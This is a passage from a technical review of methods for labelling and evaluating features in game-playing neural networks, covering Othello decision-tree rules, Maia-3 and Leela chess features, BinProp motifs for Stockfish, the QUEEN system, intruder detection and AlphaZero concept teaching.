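Researchers have also automated the writing of rules for Othello networks, without a language model. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) still described features by hand, such as one that fires when the current move is on a particular square and flips the disc to its right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no tests of the board, such as whether a certain square is empty.

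Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule. One possible rule is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". When this holds, C0 is a legal move along a diagonal, because a move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Joining the rules with OR gives the neuron's label, which also serves as its own simulator.

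In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). That corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.84 between predicted and real activations, which is higher than almost all the simulation scores for image features in earlier sections. The comparison slightly favors the trees, because Othello's rules are simple and the network had learned only to make legal moves.

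Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons as their rules imply. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose rules described one way of making a move there legal, such as along a certain diagonal. They compared positions where that diagonal made the move legal with positions where a different line did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The network therefore does use these neurons as their rules imply. But in about two thirds of the first group, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

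Four questions are also too few to identify some legal moves. Trapping three discs involves five squares (one empty, three with the opponent's discs and one with the player's own), and a tree of this depth cannot check them all. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found that the list of yes-or-no descriptions a tree can use matters more than the tree's size. Zhang fitted trees to transcoder features in a network for a smaller, 6 × 6 board. The share of features with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. Replacing single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, seldom helped. Zhang concludes that the list lacked the right concept for 13% to 20% of features.

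The decision tree can only combine the concepts it is given, so a language model might be useful here to suggest ones that nobody has listed.

### The annotations of Maia-3

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given strength will make. The researchers trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two of its middle layers and described the first 20 features from each. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, based on the positions and squares with the highest activations.

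Many captions describe patterns that chess players would recognise at once, such as "Enemy knight pinned by the active player's bishop" and "Enemy rook checking the active player's king". The researchers could make sense of some features only after seeing which square was active. Of the 38 features that the captions describe, six are marked "Not interpretable" and one more is marked "Not fully interpretable". Because the sample is small, six out of 38 is consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 7% to 30% across all features.

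The paper reports no test of the other annotations, and several would probably do badly in one. One feature fires on "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", which suggests that it is polysemantic. Two others have almost the same description, a square that pawns of both sides control, and the wording doesn't show how they differ. A program could easily check for the pinned knight, but "Active player's vulnerable king in the corner" would be harder to check because players may disagree about when a king is vulnerable.

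Monroe and colleagues labeled features of Maia-3 without selecting them first, but did not check the labels. Lin and colleagues did check their labels for Leela, but only for features they had been able to interpret. The proportion of all features in a strong chess network that have an accurate label is still unknown.

### How far language models have written such labels

People or decision trees produced all the labels described so far. Lin and colleagues report that language models "still struggle to produce reliable interpretations" of Leela's features, even when given the board, the active squares and the squares the information came from. They give no scores. They suggest that a language model working as an agent that can run its own tests might do better.

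In a related task, *CHSM8* (2026) used a language model to describe how one side had played in a chess game, and a second model had to pick the described game out of four. When the first model received only the list of moves, its labels were often false, and the second model was right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it received only a summary of facts computed from the board, such as captures and king safety, its labels were true but fitted many games equally well. With both, accuracy rose to 74%. These labels describe games, not features, but the result suggests that a feature labeller should receive computed facts, such as which pieces attack which, along with the position. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) instead feeds Leela's internal activations directly to a language model, though it explains moves and does not label features.

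Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, objects to using language models to write the labels, because such methods are hard for people to supervise and add "an additional black box layer" to the one under study. He prefers to keep a person involved, especially where the work requires expert knowledge. He grouped features automatically by when they fire. This avoids a second black box, but the groups have no names, and many features didn't fit into any of them.

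The objection has less force if the language model writes its label as code. A reader of Kutasov and Steinberg's post proposed a procedure for this:

1. Show a model such as Claude pictures of the positions that most activate a feature, and ask for an interpretation.
2. Have it write the interpretation as a function that takes a board and returns true or false, using an existing library for basic questions such as "is the king in check?"
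3. Run the function on many positions and train a linear probe on its answers. The probe turns the yes-or-no label into a graded signal that researchers can compare with the feature's activations.
4. Show the model the positions in which the probe and the feature disagree, and ask for a better function.

A chess player who can program could read the function and see exactly how it describes the feature. Running it requires no language model, so the labeller and the scorer could not miss the same errors, as two CLIP-type models might. The same reader expected the functions to become very long or to have low recall.

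Kutasov thought the idea worth trying but warned that random positions seldom contain a check. The function "the king is in check" could therefore look right for a feature that fires only on checks from a knight, as with the labels "birds" and "flying birds" earlier. If a test used 25 positions that activate the feature and 25 random ones that don't, and one of the random ones contained a check, the function's F1 would be 0.98.

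Code can avoid this problem because the function itself can collect the missing examples. If all 25 positions where the feature is silent are chosen from those where the function returns true, the function's F1 drops to 0.67, and the model can detect that none of the checks in those positions comes from a knight. Neither Kutasov nor the reader reported trying this.

### Video-game agents

For networks that play video games, a vision-language model could label features from screenshots much as it does from photographs, but very few researchers have tried this. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes close, but it uses the model to select inputs for a new agent that is meant to be interpretable from the start, not to describe features inside an existing agent. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement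 Learning* groups SAE features into written hypotheses about an agent that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, but that agent is itself a language model, so the features respond to text.

Other studies of game agents have relied on people or fixed concepts to interpret features or behaviour. *Understanding RL Vision* found features that detect objects in the platform game CoinRun. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) analysed by hand where a Minecraft agent directs its attention. DuPlessie trained an SAE on an agent that plays Ms. Pacman in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores features against concepts people defined in advance, such as the shape the agent selects. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*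 (2025) describes neurons with logical formulas, which resemble the Othello rules.

A vision-language model's labels should be easier to check for games than for photographs, because the game program records every object's position. For a feature labelled "enemy close to the player", researchers could read both positions from the game's memory and calculate the label's precision and recall without anyone looking at the screen.

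## Chess engines: explanations that fit the examples and fail on new positions

Language models can also write programs that describe a chess engine's choice of move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used such programs to test how well language models explain the preferences of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. The programs explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, not what a feature inside it responds to. The paper does not test whether these explanations match the engine's computation.

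The study is still relevant to feature labelling because the task is very similar. A language model is given a few positions that an engine rates highly and a few that it rates lower, and describes the difference. The engine's evaluation takes the place of the feature's activation. Like a label, the description should also hold for cases the language model has not seen.

### Positives, negatives and nearby negatives

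Each of the 100 test cases starts from a position in a master-level game where the best move keeps a modest advantage and the alternative loses it. Engines measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The best move is worth 75 to 125 centipawns, or a winning chance of roughly 57% to 61%, and the alternative is worth at least 75 centipawns less.

The purpose of a move may become clear only several moves later, so Press and Golubev compare later positions. Stockfish plays out several plausible continuations after the best move and after the weaker one. Positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are positives, and those that follow the weaker move are negatives. Press and Golubev keep only quiet positions, in which neither king is in check and no piece is about to be captured.

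The language model receives four positives and four negatives. It has to write a motif, a Python function that takes a board and returns True for positives and False for negatives.

Eight boards can differ in many irrelevant ways, so the test includes a third group, the nearby negatives. The researchers make one by following a line that keeps the advantage. Near the end, they have the player who is ahead make a weaker move, and Stockfish gives its best reply. If the advantage is gone, the resulting position is a nearby negative. It differs from a positive position only in the last two moves, neither of which is a capture. The language model never sees these contrastive examples, whereas the image methods described earlier also used such examples to write labels.

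The test uses eight new positions from each group:

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(\text{acc}_{\text{positives}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{negatives}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{nearby negatives}}\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the share of positions in a group on which the function $f$ gives the right answer. Balanced accuracy, which detection scoring uses, would average the first two accuracies. This score is the lowest of the three, so a motif that fails on one group scores low even if it does well on the others.

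In one test case, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" fits every example because it is true on the positives and false on the negatives. It could pass for a chess idea, since players discuss whether a pawn on d6 is weak or solid. But the pawn is also on d6 in the nearby negatives, where White has lost the advantage, so the motif only indicates which of the two first moves the position came from. If this pattern holds for all eight boards in each group, the accuracies are 100%, 100% and 0%, and the score is 0. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle.

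### The BinProp loop

Their own method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), first builds a collection of motifs that hold across many games, then picks from it to explain a particular move. The language model proposes one motif at a time for 100 steps, without any training. A program tests each motif on 200,000 positions from strong online games. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half that player is behind by the same amount. The separation measure is

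$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ is True} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ is True} \mid \text{losing})$$

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so $\Delta$ is 0.56. A motif needs a $\Delta$ above 0.01 to enter the collection.

A new motif must also differ from the existing ones. The program calculates what percentage of the winning positions with the new motif also satisfy each existing motif. If this exceeds 70% for any existing motif, the new one replaces it only if the new one has a higher $\Delta$; otherwise, the program rejects the new motif. One candidate, an advantage in pieces other than pawns, was true in 10,870 winning positions. The player to move was ahead in material in all of them, and the candidate's $\Delta$ was only 0.097, so the program rejected it. After a rejection, the language model receives the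 reason and some of the positions that caused it.

To explain a move, BinProp calculates each motif's fit, which is the lower of its accuracies on the four positive and four negative examples. It then picks the three motifs with the highest $\Delta \times \text{fit}$. Suppose a material motif has a $\Delta$ of 0.56 and a fit of 0.5, while a bishop-pair motif has a $\Delta$ of 0.04 and a fit of 1. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, so material ranks first even though the bishop pair fits the examples better.

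The formula seems to matter little, since choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least 50% worked about as well with four of the models. Choosing by $\Delta$ alone, without that minimum fit, worked much worse. With Qwen3.5, the score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

The benefit of the feedback is also uncertain. In short runs, three of the four strongest models, all but GLM-5.2, did better when they proposed each motif without seeing feedback or earlier motifs. A second experiment tested GLM-5.2 and three models not in the first, with three runs each, and three of the four did better with the full loop. The instructions also require every motif to make sense after swapping White and Black. This rules out motifs like "Black has a pawn on d6" and may account for part of BinProp's advantage.

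### Results for eight models

For comparison, each model also wrote three motifs per case directly from the eight examples. The table shows average scores in percent, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 26.5 (22.0 to 31.1) |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 24.2 (21.0 to 27.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 (13.2 to 20.6) |
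| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 18.2 (14.7 to 21.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 13.7 (8.9 to 18.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 14.4 (10.5 to 18.4) |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 7.2 (4.0 to 10.3) |

Most motifs from direct prompting were brittle, although the prompt asked for general chess concepts. One from Fable 5 checks whether White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5, and one from Opus 5 checks only that each side has a queen and at least one rook. Both fit the examples but scored zero. Direct prompting sometimes worked, however. Another motif from Opus 5 requires an advanced white pawn and no black bishop or knight in White's half of the board, and scored 87.5%.

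BinProp's best average, 29.6%, is lower than random answers would score. A function that answered at random on every board would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its scores on three groups of eight boards would average 35%. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to give the same answer on closely related boards, so they are often wrong on a whole group at once. Since a random function can outscore them while explaining nothing, the score is better for comparing motifs than for deciding whether any one of them is a good explanation.

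The same caution applies to a result that Press and Golubev take as a sign of room for improvement. When they used the test answers to pick the best motif for each case from all those the eight models had selected, up to 24 per case, the average rose to 66.0%. Picking the best of 24 random functions this way would give about 60%.

A motif can also generalise without being easy to understand. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of these is true if the player to move can win a piece, is attacking a weak pawn, has an advanced passed pawn or is attacking the king, as long as several other conditions also hold. Like a label for a polysemantic feature, it lists several different things. Another motif, from GLM-5.2, counts material only on the 16 central squares from c3 to f6.

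The method carried over to other games without further tuning. All eight models improved in Go and shogi, though three gained less than three points in shogi. In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

Two earlier methods did poorly on this test when Fable 5 wrote the explanations. Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, which uses concepts detected in Leela's activations to write about a move, scored 5.1%. An adapted version of the method from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) scored 2.4%. Cui and colleagues write plans for responding to different replies and test whether human and language model players can use them. Press and Golubev had to turn these texts into functions of a single board. A plan may lose much of its value that way, so the low score does not show that the plans are bad.

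### What chess masters preferred

The score applies only to the Python functions. A script describes in words why a function returned True on a given board, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the description for readability. The score does not measure whether a person reading the English version could classify new positions correctly.

Fifteen titled players judged the English versions. They saw two positions and two explanations from the same model, one produced with BinProp and one by direct prompting, and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger. The explanations appeared in random order, without scores or method names.

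| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the study does not show whether masters prefer its explanations. The evidence for the score is slightly better, since two of its three intervals narrowly exclude 50%.

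Press and Golubev point out that the preference is stronger on questions where the masters agreed. This would happen even if agreement were unrelated to the quality of the explanations. If each master independently chose BinProp 60% of the time, pairs of masters who agreed would choose it 69% of the time, and groups of three who all agreed would choose it 77% of the time. The relationship with score differences is more informative. Among questions with at least 75% agreement, the preference for the higher-scoring explanation rose from 63.7% when the scores differed by at least 25 points to 76.9% when they differed by at least 75.

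The researchers also tested whether better-scoring motifs help choose better moves. They drew many sets of ten motifs and, for each set, fitted a linear formula that estimates Stockfish's evaluation of a position from which of the ten are true. They then applied each formula to pairs of positions, one reached by Stockfish's best move and one by a weaker move, and recorded how often the first got the higher estimate. This happened more often for sets with higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.66. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because a motif already scores well by being true after the best move and false after the weaker one.

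### Connecting a language model to the chess network

The language models in these experiments receive boards but none of the engine's computations. By contrast, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* introduces QUEEN, a system that connects a language model, SmolLM3, directly to Leela's network. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and little or no specific training in chess. The researchers added layers at 16 points in SmolLM3 so that it can use Leela's activations for all 64 squares. SmolLM3's early layers receive activations from Leela's early layers, and its later layers receive them from Leela's later layers.

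Training began by adjusting the added layers, while Leela's weights and nearly all of SmolLM3's stayed fixed. The model answered questions whose answers a program could compute, such as which pieces are on the g-file or which can give check. Some questions were about the board after up to eight further moves. On new positions, accuracy on the four kinds of question ranged from 96.1% to nearly 100%. A language model can therefore learn to read facts about the board from another network's activations, though none of these questions were about what an individual feature responds to.

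QUEEN then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, it trained for seven rounds on explanations derived from its own. In each round, it named three promising moves and explained the position after each move. Another language model merged the three texts into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the merged text if it contained a better line of play than before.

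The researchers judged the explanations in three ways. First, they measured how good the recommended moves were by playing games. QUEEN's estimated rating was 2697 after 32 games, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale.

The second measure was the share of QUEEN's predicted continuations that contained no mistake. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. The share was 68.8% on tactical puzzles and 66.6% on ordinary positions, slightly higher than for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. About a third of QUEEN's continuations contained a mistake, though rarely on the first move.

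The third was the quality of the prose, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 5.

| Model | Moves and variations discussed | Chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

A text scores low on chess concepts if, for example, it calls a move a fork when the move attacks only one piece. On the judge's scale, a 3 means that the text is generally correct but has serious errors of this kind, and QUEEN's average is below 3. One of the published explanations describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The researchers suspect that such errors spread when the texts are merged, because the merging model is instructed not to add anything of its own.

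GPT-5.6 Sol also gave the highest concept score to its own explanations, and language models are unreliable judges of chess prose. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier language model judge that also had access to engine analysis. The judge rated 96.9% of GPT-5.4's commentaries as highly relevant, and it gave that rating just as often when at least half of a commentary's factual claims were wrong. For their own judge, Hebbar and colleagues split each commentary into small claims and provide chess programs for checking them. Of 29 claims that four experienced players all confidently marked as wrong, this judge missed 48% without the programs and 21% with them. The judge of QUEEN's prose received Stockfish's preferred lines, which help to assess moves but do not show whether something is a fork.

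### Do QUEEN's explanations describe Leela?

QUEEN could copy Leela's preferred move and make up a reason for it. The researchers tested for this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal strength. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, so it does not just copy. But where the two disagree, QUEEN's explanation cannot explain Leela's choice. Even where they agree, the test does not show that the stated reason led to the move.

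QUEEN plays much better with access to Leela's activations. The researchers also trained a version that received a written list of the pieces instead. After the initial training on explanations, that version chose an acceptable first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version connected to Leela.

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, made a closer comparison with a similar system. They gave two versions of a language model a text summary of Leela's assessment, and gave one of them Leela's activations as well. Skilled players preferred the commentary of the version with activations in 72.2% of 180 judgments. Its lead was larger for insight than for accuracy. Harini and colleagues call the loss from relying on text "verbalization debt". However, the summary typically listed only the top moves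 with their probabilities and values. A fuller description might lose less, so the experiment does not show how much of Leela's assessment could be put into words.

### Recovering a move from its explanation

An explanation that fits a move should help a reader identify the move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it, and a program removed every explicit mention of a move from the explanation. A second model, the decoder, then guessed the move from the board and the remaining text, a role similar to the simulator's in feature labelling.

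When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its own move from between 38% and 40% of the explanations, depending on their style, but named the puzzle's correct solution for only 6% to 9%. It may have recovered its own move more often because it chooses the same move again when it sees the same board, not because the explanations reveal it. With Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 32B as the decoder, recovery of the chosen move fell below 10%.

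Parfenova ran controls with these two decoders on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often they recovered the chosen move.

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The decoders gained little from the masked explanations beyond what they got from the board, and the small differences could be chance. They are also weak at chess and often failed to name any move, so a stronger decoder might find more in the same text. The masking program left words about promotion in 57% of a sample of explanations, and in an endgame such a word can reveal the move. A stricter version removed these words but may also have removed legitimate reasons.

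Irrelevant explanations reduced accuracy. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5 32B, rank all legal moves. Given only the board, it placed the correct move in its top three in 42% of puzzles. When she added a short explanation from a different puzzle, the share fell to 26%.

Chess terms in an explanation were also a poor indicator of a good move. When explanations for rook endings used terms typical of such endings, the decoder recovered the chosen move more often (52% versus 40%), but the move was correct less often (9% versus 14%). GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025 whose moves in these puzzles were legal only about half the time, so these results may not apply to current models.

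### What each test would miss

Suppose White moves a rook to d1, and the explanation is that the move pins Black's knight on d7 to the queen on d8. The table shows how four kinds of test would deal with different mistakes in this explanation.

| Mistake | Nearby negatives | Claims checked with chess programs | QUEEN's rating and continuations | Move recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pin is real, but White is better for another reason | detected if the pin remains after White loses the advantage | missed | missed | missed |
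| The queen is on c7, so there is no pin | detected | detected | missed | missed |
| The rook move is a mistake | not tested, because Stockfish supplies the moves | detected if the text praises the move | detected | detected only by comparison with the correct move |
| The pin played no part in how the system chose the move | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The first mistake corresponds to "Black has a pawn on d6", and only nearby negatives can detect it. Checking claims one by one would find no error, because every claim is true. Hebbar and colleagues also compare commentaries with ideas that experts consider important, but this measures what a commentary leaves out, so mentioning the irrelevant pin alongside the right idea would not lower the score.

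Nearby negatives can also lower the score of a correct explanation. If the pin wins the knight two moves later, the pin will be gone from the quiet positions that follow. A motif that checks for the pin would then return False on the positives and score zero, even though the pin was the reason for the move. The test therefore works better for lasting advantages than for short tactics.

Detecting the last mistake requires an experiment on the system itself. Switching off features, as Lin and colleagues did with the pawn on g2, could show whether Leela uses a pin. For Stockfish, the experiment would also have to cover the search, because the network only evaluates positions, and Stockfish chooses a move by comparing a very large number of them.

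## Concepts conveyed without words

All the tests so far score a text or a program, so a feature counts as unexplained if nobody can write one for it. Paulo and Belrose (2026) reject that standard in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't, even without being able to say how. People recognise their friends' faces in this way, though few could describe a face well enough for a stranger to find it in a crowd.

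Labels are useful because people can search, combine and share them. But a score based on a label depends on the labeller's skill as well as on the feature, and a test without labels removes that source of error.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose's main test, intruder detection, uses five short texts. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the fifth. A person or a language model picks the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The score is the accuracy averaged over ten levels of activation strength.

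The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 SAE features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on mostly the same features, and the rank correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.83. However, the human results come from two specialists who saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature on average, so one answer could change a feature's score by 5 to 10 percentage points.

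Their other method, example embedding scoring, needs only a small embedding model. For a new text with embedding $q$, it calculates

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^{-})\right)$$

where the $e_i^{+}$ are embeddings of texts that activate the feature, the $e_i^{-}$ are embeddings of texts that don't, and the cosine measures similarity. The score is the AUC, the probability that $\Delta$ is higher for a new activating text than for a new non-activating one.

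Paulo and Belrose compared both methods with two scores that use labels, detection and fuzzing. In fuzzing, a language model uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens in a text.

| Method | Uses a label | Highlights tokens | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | no | yes | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | yes | yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | no | yes | 0.75 |
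| Detection | yes | no | 0.48 |

Fuzzing agrees with the human results as closely as the methods without labels do. The highlighting seems to matter more than the label, since detection is the only method that doesn't show which tokens are active. For these features, then, being recognisable and being easy to label mostly go together. The study doesn't single out features with high intruder accuracy but poor labels, which would be the best evidence that people can recognise something the explainer can't put into words.

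The embedding score also depends partly on labels. Ordinary embedding models did badly, so Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned one on about 300 features from another network, each of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Without that training, the correlation with human accuracy was only 0.42.

A good intruder score shows that the activating examples have something in common, but not that the person has identified what the feature responds to. With the feature that fires on flying birds but not on perched ones, a person who thinks it responds to all birds will fail only when the intruder happens to be a perched bird, which is rare. Polysemantic features can also score well. Suppose a feature fires equally often on fences and on snow. Half the time, the four activating examples will be all of one kind or split two and two, so only the intruder lacks a match. The other half of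 the time, they will split three and one, and the person will have to guess between the intruder and the unmatched example. Someone who knows nothing about the feature would therefore still average 75%.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. Llama 70B picked out a weak activation among the strongest ones 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different. It picked out a strong activation among weak ones about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A short label usually doesn't describe how the texts differ with activation strength.

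### The same tests on pictures and boards

Paulo and Belrose tested only text models, but their method draws on earlier experiments with images. In the largest of these, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new pictures activates it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. However, the new pictures had the most extreme activations in the collection, and accuracy fell sharply with less extreme ones.

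An intruder test on images could show five pictures, each with its inactive parts masked. Real activations tend to cover connected areas such as a lamp or a wing, so leaving randomly chosen patches visible in the intruder would reveal which picture is the intruder. Using the active area of a different feature would avoid this. The choice of intruder also matters, because a person who thinks the spider-web feature represents "spider" would pass with almost any intruder except a spider without a web.

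*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the monosemanticity score, which is similar to example embedding and measures how alike the images that activate a feature are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that this score depends heavily on which network supplies the embeddings, because some networks give almost all images similar embeddings. Subtracting the similarity to non-activating images, as Paulo and Belrose do for texts, should remove part of this problem. If a network adds 0.3 to the similarity of every pair, the average similarity rises by 0.3 but $\Delta$ stays the same.

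For a chess feature, the five examples would be positions with the feature's active squares marked. All five should come from the same stage of the game, since anyone could spot an opening among four endgames. Press and Golubev's nearby negatives would make good intruders because they differ from the positives by only two moves. An embedding test would be harder to set up because the chess network, the obvious source of embeddings, also computes the feature, and activating positions could have similar embeddings for that reason alone.

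The score would also depend on who takes the test. A grandmaster might easily recognize a feature that tracks a long-term plan, while a club player might not recognize it at all.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such plans to some of the world's strongest players. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that Leela reimplements. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the researchers used both the network and the search to find concepts that people might not know.

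They represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. For a given position, they take the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and one that its search rates lower, then solve

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the layer's activations after $t$ moves of the better continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ holds those for the worse one. The concept must be at least as present throughout the better continuation as in the worse one, and minimising the sum of absolute values keeps $v$ simple. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, and their values after the first and second moves are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in the better continuation, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions because 3 and 4 are both larger than 1. An all-zero direction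 would also meet the printed conditions, so the calculation presumably requires a minimum difference. The researchers add more weak continuations that branch off later, which reduces the chance of finding a direction that mixes several concepts.

Most of the resulting directions are useless or already familiar, so two filters follow.

1. **Teachability.** The researchers collect other positions in which the direction separates AlphaZero's preferred plan from a weaker one. They look for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They train this student on some of the positions and test it on the rest. It has to learn more than it does from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidates.
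2. **Novelty.** The researchers try to rebuild the direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once for positions from its own games and once for positions from grandmaster games. They keep the concept only if its own games always give the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 1.7% of the candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so some players may already know these concepts. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's games, because the concepts come from positions in those games.

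Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
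|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead played it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

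Each plan is easy to describe in words, but what they have in common is much harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but this description would fit many good moves. They acknowledge that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts and that the connection between the examples is not immediately clear.

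The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is limited. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error.

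The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have looked for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, but add that players at this level already do so routinely. The researchers did include a control for the student network, which they also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters the same random positions, or puzzles for a different concept, would show how much of the improvement depends on the concept.

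The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts at every stage and may have put the concepts into words for themselves, so even a clear improvement would not prove that words cannot express them.

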